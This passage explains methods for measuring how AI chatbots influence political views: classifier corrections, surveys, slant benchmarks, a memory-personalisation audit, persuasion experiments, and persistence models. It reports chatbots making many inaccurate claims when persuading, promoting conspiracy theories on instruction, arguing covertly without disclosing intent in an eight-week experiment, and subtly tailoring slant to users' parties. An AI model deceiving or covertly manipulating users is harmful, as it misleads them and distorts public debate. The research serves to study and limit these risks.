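Here the flagged share is 0.01098, so the true share is (0.01098 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00098 / 0.98 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

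The correction works only if the auditor knows the specificity very precisely. If the true figure is 98.9% and the auditor assumes 99%, every one of those flags could be a false alarm. If it is 99.1%, the true share is about 2 in 1,000, twice the estimate. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would require checking about 38,000 ordinary conversations by hand.

The error rates must also come from the same kind of conversations as the count. Zu's classifier had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 79% on 3,000 hand-labelled messages. With those rates and WildChat's 3.3%, the formula gives a true share of about −24%, which is impossible. The error rates are for single messages, while the 3.3% is for whole conversations. Zu also chose the test messages by category instead of at random, and they probably included many more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, most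 of which is easy to recognise as non-political. Zu doesn't apply the correction and advises reading the percentages as a measure of broad contact with public affairs.

Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations is an easier check. In a sample of 500 from the example above, about 45 would be correctly flagged, which implies roughly 700 to 1,300 correct flags in total. This doesn't find the conversations the classifier missed, but in this example it missed only 10.

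Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier with a human's ratings on just 50 conversations, all in English, which yielded 350 ratings. The two agreed exactly 74% of the time and were within one severity level 96% of the time. The classifier flagged only 0.076% of all conversations as severe, so false alarms can't exceed that share. But 50 conversations are too few to establish what share of those flags were right, so the figure of 76,000 a day could be much too high. It could also be too low, because a cheaper model screened the conversations first, and in a separate test it threw out about 12% of those that the main classifier would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues say their method doesn't provide high-precision estimates.

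### Surveys and donated histories

It is easier to count messages or conversations from logs than to count people. Surveys can count people, including users of every chatbot, but the results depend heavily on the question asked. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), cites two surveys that put US adults' use of AI for election information at 8% and 40%. Using the higher figure would make the estimated exposure five times as large. Luettgau and colleagues' figure of 13% of eligible UK voters is between the two, but comes from another country and an earlier election. Few people can reliably say how often they asked about one tax last month, and a survey can't recover the slant of the answers they got.

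Researchers can use donated chat histories to see how often one person returns to an issue and what the chatbot said each time. Under the EU's data protection law, people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them and pass it on to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the histories of 300 ChatGPT users this way and also surveyed them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) extended the method to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and gathered 171,264 conversations from 613 people, or about 280 per person.

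One drawback is that donors are volunteers. Many come from websites where people do small tasks for pay, and someone with embarrassing conversations may not take part. The samples are also small for any particular issue. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned the tax, all 613 histories would contain about 170 such conversations, many perhaps from the same few people. Donated histories are therefore better for estimating how often users return to an issue than how many users there are. They can also show how far people's survey answers differ from what they did.

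### Scoring slant over many prompts

A researcher can measure a chatbot's slant by asking it questions and scoring the answers. One question isn't enough to judge a company fairly, because small changes in wording can change the answer. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks for text on each issue in thousands of ways. The researchers started with 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots and extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about" followed by the issue. Combining every template with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each issue gives about 2.49 million prompts.

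A language model then rates each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Röttger and colleagues checked these ratings against 500 human ratings. The model sometimes confused "only" with "mostly", but it almost never mistook a response in favour for one against. The slant on an issue is the share of responses in favour minus the share against, as in the exposure table.

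Röttger and colleagues tested eight models in November 2024. On at least 70% of the issues, each model took the same stance in at least half its responses to neutral prompts, though that stance was often neutral. On the death penalty, the models scored around −0.5, while Democratic voters on a US polling website were almost evenly split, at −0.04. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues with polling data, and they were very similar to one another. The slants of the three chatbots in the earlier example would partly cancel if they were independent, but the models' slants in this test mostly weren't independent.

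These scores are out of date because people now use newer models, but the method still works. An auditor would need to make two changes before using it to fill in the slant column. The first is to add ordinary questions, because IssueBench tests writing requests, which made up only 13% of the political messages in Zu's data. Röttger and colleagues say their procedure could be extended to ordinary questions. The second is to give more weight to the wordings people use most, because IssueBench weights every template equally.

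Scores also need regular updating because companies change their models. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracked models during the campaign. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports that the team put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily for four months and collected over 16 million responses. Repeated testing on this scale is feasible, and Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for making it permanent in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*.

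### The Princeton audit of personalised answers

Most audits send their questions through an API, a connection that lets software query a model directly, so the model has no history with the person asking. But people who use the ChatGPT app often have a history with it, because its memory feature draws on their earlier conversations. If someone once mentioned a job at an oil company, that could affect what ChatGPT tells them about a candidate's energy policy.

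CITP tested this from October 31 to November 3, just before the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first reported their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT a set of questions about the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news, and whom to vote for given what the user cared about most.

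The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so answers with memory on and off would differ somewhat even if memory had no effect. The difference between the two memory-off answers shows how large this chance variation is. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on. A judge with a steady lean would misjudge both settings by about the same amount, so most of that error cancels when the two settings are compared.

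A personalised and an unpersonalised answer differed in slant by 0.12 SD more than two unpersonalised answers did (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Part of this difference arose because answers were 0.10 SD more favourable to the participant's own party when memory was on (p < 0.05). The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised.

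An API audit of the same questions could miss this. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans ask, the opposite shifts cancel, so the audit's average slant is right, but it doesn't show that the two groups received different information. If most of a chatbot's users belong to one party, the average would be wrong too. An auditor therefore needs answers from real accounts, or realistic imitations of them, to fill separate rows for people with different politics.

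The shift of a tenth of a point is too small for a reader to notice in a single answer, and CITP didn't measure whether it changed anyone's beliefs. The results are preliminary and cover 160 people, one chatbot and four days. They may also understate the effect of personalisation, because chatbots can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The questions were also the same for everyone, whereas people reveal more about their politics when they ask in their own words.

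### What company logs miss

Logs record the person who typed the question, but not everyone who reads the answer. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 cases in which people had Claude write complete news articles for social media platforms, mostly on military and political subjects. The users asked for text that would evade AI detectors. Each case counts as one conversation in the logs, but thousands of people may have read the article, and most wouldn't have known an AI wrote it.

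AI summaries in search results are a bigger gap. CITP cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said they see these at least sometimes. The summaries appear whether or not the person wanted an AI's answer, so a survey that asks only about chatbots leaves them out. The search company could count how often it shows a summary, but it can't easily tell whether anyone read it.

People also use more than one provider. Suppose 1.5 million people discussed the tax with one company's chatbot and 900,000 with another's. The companies' reports add up to 2.4 million, but if 400,000 people discussed it with both, the correct number is 2 million. Neither company can see the overlap in its own logs. Researchers can ask about it in a survey, or observe it directly if people donate their histories from several services. The published figures from Clio and OpenAI's consumer data also leave out business accounts,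 although people can just as easily ask about the tax at work.

### The privacy cost

To protect users, Clio's model leaves private details out of its notes on each conversation, the system drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a final automated check removes descriptions that still contain something private. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that these steps don't mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can leak from summaries of this kind. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the material it was about to publish. They couldn't identify any, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which protects people better but also hides small issues, such as a local referendum that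 only a few hundred users discussed.

OpenAI adds random noise to its published figures, which mathematically guarantees that the figures reveal very little about any one message. The guarantee applies to messages rather than people, so it is weaker for someone who sent hundreds. The noise also has the most effect on small categories, such as a single issue in a single region.

An exposure table requires more data than either company publishes. Filling the frequency column requires linking all of one person's conversations about an issue. Anthropic's privacy assessment relies partly on each study drawing a fresh random sample, and the company says it would have to revisit the assessment if it allowed research that followed users over time. Separate rows for supporters and opponents also require knowing people's politics. A company that inferred this for every user would have a list of millions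 of people's political views, which a campaign or a hostile government would want.

Asking for consent avoids most of this. CITP's participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used software that removed names and contact details on the donor's own device. The researchers still won't publish the conversations, because a combination of life events can identify someone without a name. If just 5,000 randomly chosen adults agreed to take part, researchers could measure the share of people who asked about the tax, 20% in the example, to within about 1 percentage point, without having to infer the politics of other users.

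## Measuring the effect of one conversation

An exposure table shows how many people received slanted answers, but not how much those answers changed their beliefs. Software alone can't measure that change. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a UK AI Security Institute researcher explains that automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's answers, but their effect depends on the reader, their existing views, and the context. The institute therefore relies on randomised trials with people.

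### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments on a total of 76,977 UK adults, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The procedure is typical:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explains their view in writing.
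2. Software randomly assigns them either to a conversation with an AI model about the statement or to a control group that has no such conversation.
3. Those in the conversation group exchange at least two rounds of messages with the model, and at most ten.
4. Everyone rates the statement again.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the conversation group's.

Because the assignment is random, the two groups would have given about the same final ratings on average without the conversation. The difference between their average ratings therefore estimates the conversation's effect.

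Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise, since most of the variation in final ratings existed before the conversation. Suppose final ratings have an SD of 25 points and a correlation of 0.9 with the first ones. The adjustment reduces the unexplained SD to about 11 points. An experiment then needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, compared with 9,800 without the adjustment. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a tenth of a point would take about 186,000 people in each group, even with the adjustment.

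Dropout can bias the comparison if more people leave one group than the other. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants left after random assignment. When the researchers assumed these people hadn't changed their minds, the main results stayed the same.

### Control topic, scale and instructions

If the control group does nothing, researchers can't tell whether an effect came from discussing the topic or just from chatting with an AI. Many therefore give the control group a conversation about something else. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a chat with GPT-4o on a non-political subject. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) mostly used an unrelated video, which doesn't control for the experience of chatting.

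The studies also use different units. Both Hackenburg papers report effects in "percentage points", meaning points on the 0-to-100 agreement scale, while Chen and colleagues report the change in the share of people who support a policy. With the bell-shaped curve from the earlier example (average 50, SD 25), a rise of 10 scale points lifts the share above the midpoint by about 15.5 percentage points. A 15-point effect in Chen and colleagues' units could therefore describe the same shift as a 10-point effect in the Hackenburg papers.

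Researchers also have to decide whether to tell the model to persuade people or only to discuss the issue with them. Most tell it to persuade, because they want to know what a political campaign or propagandist could achieve with it. The result measures how well the model persuades when told to, and ordinary conversations may have a much smaller effect.

### What makes a model persuasive

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Conversations moved people towards the model's side by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points if they had disagreed at the start. A conversation with GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than a 200-word message by the same model. An earlier paper, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither interactive messages nor messages customised to the reader were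 clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the AI to see which ones mattered:

- **Model size.** Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- **Post-training**, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive and then sent that reply. This added 2.3 points for open-source models, and it made a small one that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.
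- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the participant, such as their initial view and the reasons for it, added only 0.4 points.
- **Information.** A prompt to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just asked the model to be as persuasive as possible.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in effect between versions of the experiment. But claims became less accurate as their number grew. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence did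 not make it more persuasive.

The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether their partner was human. In the experiments on ten UK policies, ordinary members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points relative to the control group. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, and elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, by 8.3. The AI models moved people by about 14 points.

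The AI had its advantage when it wrote faster and at greater length than the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A company could therefore change its chatbot's effect per conversation just by making answers longer or shorter, so an estimate made before such an update may no longer apply.

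### Differences between models and issues

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, chatbots that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the policy. Chatbots also moved people 13.6 points against a higher minimum wage, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement, a figure the researchers took from an earlier study and adjusted to fit the new sample. These are effects per contact, and a conversation took much more of a person's time than the video or the advertisement, typically running to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

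In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. The information prompt did not make the chatbots more persuasive overall. Across both issues, it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, while Claude's rose slightly from 17.4 to 20.3. This conflicts with the 2025 finding that the same prompt worked best. Chen and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the model, so an auditor can't safely apply one model's figure to another.

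How far one conversation shifts people's views depends partly on the issue. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a set of election experiments by Lin and colleagues. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by only 2 to 3 points out of 100. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that Trump's supporters shifted almost 4 points towards Harris.

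Lin and colleagues found larger effects in similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to Scientific American. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had effects of 10 points or more. A likely reason is that most Americans had firm opinions of Trump and Harris, but few had thought much about psychedelics. Using the average of such results for every issue would overstate a chatbot's influence on familiar questions and understate it on obscure ones.

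Lin and colleagues also checked the models' claims. Claims supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to facts.

### Conspiracy theories and the effect of requiring accuracy

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades better when it argues for the truth. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to a model that either promoted or debunked the theory. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

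| Model | Promoting | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, with an instruction to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These figures are changes from before to after the conversation, with no control group. Costello and colleagues left one out because earlier experiments of this type had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else. Subtracting one column from the other would also remove any drift common to both groups. For GPT-4o without safeguards, the difference is 25.7 points. Drift could still distort how much of that difference is attributed to promoting and how much to debunking.

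Without an instruction to argue truthfully, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. The instruction cut the effect of promotion by roughly two thirds and left debunking almost as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model with this instruction didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote one, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. It persuaded people largely with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

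Costello and colleagues told the newer models that they could invent evidence. A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

### Influence nobody asked for

People seldom ask a chatbot to persuade them. In Zu's collections of real conversations, about 90% of political messages asked for information, help with writing, or work on a document. An experiment on ordinary use should therefore give people tasks like these and not assign the model a side to argue.

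Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, using short texts instead of conversations. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two historical events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read ones that GPT-4o had written with no political instruction, with a liberal framing or with a conservative framing. All were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

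| GPT-4o's summaries | Average score | Difference from Wikipedia (3.47) | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No political instruction | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The uninstructed summaries moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. A difference of 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 equals 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is similar to the effect of Lin and colleagues' chatbots on American voters, although those chatbots were meant to persuade.

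However, the evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The effect was statistically significant across all readers (p < 0.05), but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. A further analysis gave moderate support for no effect within each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect on readers as a whole.

The researchers also chose events that few people know about. Karell, one of the researchers, thinks summaries of something like the September 11 attacks would probably have changed nobody's views (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show how much Wikipedia itself changed people's views, or in which direction.

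Luettgau and colleagues had people look up political topics themselves, which is closer to how people use chatbots, and detected no difference between chatbots and search in their effect on political views. The two studies suggest that an ordinary conversation often has little effect beyond that of a close substitute, but neither gives a figure that applies to other issues or to current models.

### What the design cannot show

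The participants are paid for their attention. In the 2025 experiments they could have stopped after two rounds of messages and still received their fee, but they stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes on average, which suggests that the conversations interested them. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Someone who asks about a tax while cooking dinner may read only the first two sentences of the answer.

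The volunteers may also differ from the people who use chatbots most. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. A sample with too few frequent users would therefore tend to overstate the effect on a chatbot's regular audience.

Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, especially in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). But several findings suggest that politeness can't account for most of the large effects. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people in the 2026 experiments a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser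 gave 7 pence more. Part of the effect on political attitudes was still measurable months later, when participants had little reason to please the researchers.

A small bias matters much more when measuring the effect of ordinary use. If politeness adds half a point to the result, a measured effect of 10 points is still large, but a measured effect of half a point could be entirely due to politeness. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about many issues, so that participants can't easily tell which one the experiment is about.

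Most experiments take the second measurement within minutes, before the change has had time to fade. They also usually present only one side. In an election, a voter may also hear the opposite case from a friend, a newspaper or another chatbot, and the two effects could partly cancel.

### Why a limit needs the effect of ordinary use

A model's greatest possible effect and its usual effect can differ widely, so neither can be inferred from the other. A highly persuasive model may give balanced answers unless someone tells it to take a side. Another may refuse every request for propaganda and still give slanted answers to ordinary questions. For example, GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories doesn't show how its explanation of a tax affects readers. If a limit applied only to the results of persuasion tests, a company could meet it by training its model to refuse requests to persuade,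 without changing the model's ordinary influence.

Using the maximum to estimate the total causes the opposite error. In the tax example, each conversation raised support by 1 point. Replacing this with the 9.4 points from the 2025 experiments would make the estimate more than nine times as high as it should be.

The maximum effect still matters because some people use these models to persuade others. Suppose 1% of conversations on an issue come from a campaign's chatbot that moves people by 9.4 points, and the other 99% are ordinary conversations that move them by 0.1 points in the same direction. The average effect is then 0.01 × 9.4 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.19 points, and each kind of conversation contributes roughly half. An auditor needs to know both effects and the share of conversations to which each applies.

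The most direct way to measure ordinary influence is to have people ask the public version of the chatbot about an issue in their own words, and compare them with people who use the baseline. But detecting an effect of 0.4 points would take nearly 12,000 people per group under the assumptions used earlier, and the auditor would need a new experiment for each issue.

Researchers could measure the effect with fewer people by exaggerating the slant. They could randomly assign people to see answers that all favour the tax or answers that all oppose it. If support in the two groups ends up 8 points apart, changing the slant from −1 to +1 raises support by 8 points, or 4 points per unit of slant. A chatbot with a measured slant of +0.1 would then move people by an estimated 0.4 points. Detecting an 8-point difference takes only about 30 people per group, although a precise estimate would take more.

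This method assumes that a tenth of the slant has a tenth of the effect, and that slant works equally well in both directions. The second assumption may not hold, because Shu and colleagues found that liberal summaries moved readers of every political leaning, while conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives. Researchers should therefore test a few intermediate levels of slant on each side and check whether the effect rises steadily with slant before using it to estimate the influence of ordinary answers.

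## Measuring effects that build up over weeks and months

Someone who asks a chatbot about the tax in March may ask again in April, before the change in their belief from March has fully faded. The total change over a year depends on how far each month's answers move the person and how quickly each change fades.

### A simple model of build-up

Suppose a chatbot's answers push a user's support for the tax up by *e* points every month, and a fraction *r* of any earlier shift survives from one month to the next. Then:

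this month's shift = *r* × last month's shift + *e*

The shift grows at first because each month's push is larger than the amount that fades. As the shift grows, more of it fades each month, until the loss equals the push and growth stops. Setting this month's shift equal to last month's gives the level at which it settles, *e*/(1 − *r*). The table shows two cases with a push of 0.5 points a month.

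| Fraction retained each month (*r*) | Shift after 1 month | After 2 months | After 12 months | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 3.6 | 5 |

These cases look the same in an experiment that measures beliefs straight after one conversation, although one ends with five times as much influence as the other. Persistence matters as much as the size of each push. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final level to 10 points, as does doubling *e*.

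Short experiments also miss more of the total shift when the changes are more durable. After two months, the shift has reached 75% of its final level if *r* is 0.5, but only 19% if *r* is 0.9.

### How much of a change remains

Researchers measure persistence by surveying the treatment and control groups again later and dividing the remaining difference between them by the original difference. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. About a third of the shift in Lin and colleagues' election experiments remained several weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

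The 2026 experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

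No constant *r* fits both the one-month and the ten-month results. If 40% of a change survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. For 14% to be left, 82% would have to survive each month, about twice what the one-month follow-up found. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of a change fades within weeks and the rest fades slowly. A change that falls to 40% after one month and 14% after ten keeps about 89% of what remains each month between those two points.

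The model can allow for this. If a person receives the same push every month, the final level is *e* multiplied by the sum of what remains of this month's push, last month's, and every earlier one:

*e* × (1 + 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.89 + 0.40 × 0.89² + …) ≈ 4.6 × *e*

With a monthly push of 0.5 points, the shift settles at about 2.3 points. An auditor who had only the one-month follow-up, and used 0.4 as a constant *r*, would predict 0.8 points. The ten-month result is also uncertain, and the two ends of its 95% interval give final levels of about 1.3 and 4.6 points.

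Whether an effect lasts also depends on what changed. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* includes a follow-up of 1,627 people at least four weeks after they talked with chatbots that had a political identity. The conversations had reduced hostility between party supporters, but this effect was no longer detectable by the follow-up. However, people whose own side's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as 3.9 points further from their own position, down from 5.4 at first. In contrast, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that polarisation fell by 20 percentage points after conversations with an AI, and that the effects persisted for a month.

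How long an effect lasts may also depend on the kind of argument. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tracked attitudes towards free trade and legal markets in kidneys for 18 weeks after conversations with GPT-3.5. Emotional, moral and narrative arguments all changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week, but only the narrative arguments remained effective later. If this holds more widely, two chatbots with the same initial effect per conversation could have different cumulative effects because one tells more stories.

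Some studies have found no fading, but they were too short or too small to rule it out. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, conversations with an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 on the study's scale both immediately afterward and 14 days later, but the 95% interval for the amount lost extends to 0.091, so nearly half the effect could have disappeared. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports changes that lasted about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up.

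### Confidence may fall more easily than it rises

A slanted chatbot may affect people who already agree with its slant differently from people who don't. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people on issues such as housing, immigration and the economy. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to strengthen the participant's view, weaken it, or discuss a non-political topic. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views by about 4 percentage points, and the reduction lasted up to 21 days. The researchers found no evidence that the AI could make people more confident.

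If this pattern is general, a chatbot that favours the tax would make opponents less sure of themselves month after month, while supporters' confidence would stay about the same. The model would then need a separate *e* for each group. People can become less sure without changing sides, so a survey that asks only whether they support the tax would miss this effect, even though it may make them easier to move later.

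In the sycophancy experiments described earlier, by contrast, flattering chatbots made people more certain. The effect may depend on how a chatbot supports someone's view, so an auditor should measure confidence directly for each system.

### Errors in measuring persistence

Asking the same question twice can create a false impression of a lasting effect. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested in three countries whether using a chatbot had helped people judge claims a week later. The American results seemed to show some benefit, but people in every group did better on claims they had seen before than on new ones. No group showed a significant lasting benefit overall. A control group that answers the same questions removes this problem, and new questions on the same issue provide a further check.

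Participants who drop out of a study can also distort its results. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment on correcting misconceptions, in which some participants discussed their misconception with an AI and others read a textbook correction or had a neutral chat. The original article compared immediate results for everyone with later results for those who completed the follow-ups. If people who have gone back to their old belief are less likely to complete the follow-ups, this comparison makes the effect look more durable than it is.

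The gap between groups can also shrink for two reasons. Suppose a conversation puts people 10 points ahead of the control group, and two months later they are 6 points ahead. Either they have drifted back by 4 points, or the control group has moved up by 4 after hearing the same arguments elsewhere. In both cases the chatbot's influence compared with the baseline has fallen to 6 points. But the second case isn't evidence of forgetting, and much more of the effect could persist on an issue that the news doesn't cover.

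### An eight-week field experiment

Most of this evidence comes from conversations that researchers arranged about a chosen issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during weeks of use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms:

- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them
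- the same chatbot without this modification
- the unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. On a 0-to-100 scale with an SD of 25, the attitude shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points, so the open conversation was about as persuasive as those in the 2025 experiments.

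Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from some of the same research group, separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paid experiments largely ensure that participants receive the message. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still.

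The result is good evidence against using the effect of an open conversation to estimate what a covertly slanted chatbot does on one issue. It's less clear why the effect was so small. The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, so the average depends on how many people raised it and how far the arguments moved them. If one person in ten received the arguments, an average of 0.034 SD across everyone would mean an average shift of 0.34 SD among those who did, almost as large as the effect of an open conversation. If everyone received them, the covert arguments were weak. Under the first explanation, the average effect could be much larger on an issue that most users ask about, such as the main question in an election campaign.

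The sample is also too small to estimate the effect precisely. If the three arms were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. Adjusting for an earlier measure that correlated 0.8 with the later one would give a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.09 SD. That would exclude anything close to the effect of the open conversation, but include both no effect and an effect twice the estimate. A weaker correlation would widen the interval.

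### What eight weeks can't settle

Suppose the true effect is 0.034 SD and the covert chatbot keeps running. If we treat the eight weeks as two equal monthly pushes, the build-up model predicts a final shift of about 1 point on the 0-to-100 scale if a constant 40% of the effect survives each month, and about 4.5 points if a constant 90% does. If fading slows over time, as the ten-month follow-up suggests, the model predicts about 2.8 points. All three predictions start from the same eight-week result, so an experiment would have to last at least a year, or follow people after the persuasion stops, to show which is closest.

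The chatbot also argued against each person's existing view, so it lowered support for the policy among supporters and raised it among opponents. Across a whole population, those shifts would largely cancel out. An unintended slant pushes everyone in the same direction, and it can affect ordinary explanations as well as arguments. Each slanted explanation may well have a smaller effect than a persuasive argument, but users have less reason to notice the slant or argue back. The experiment wasn't designed to measure this kind of influence.

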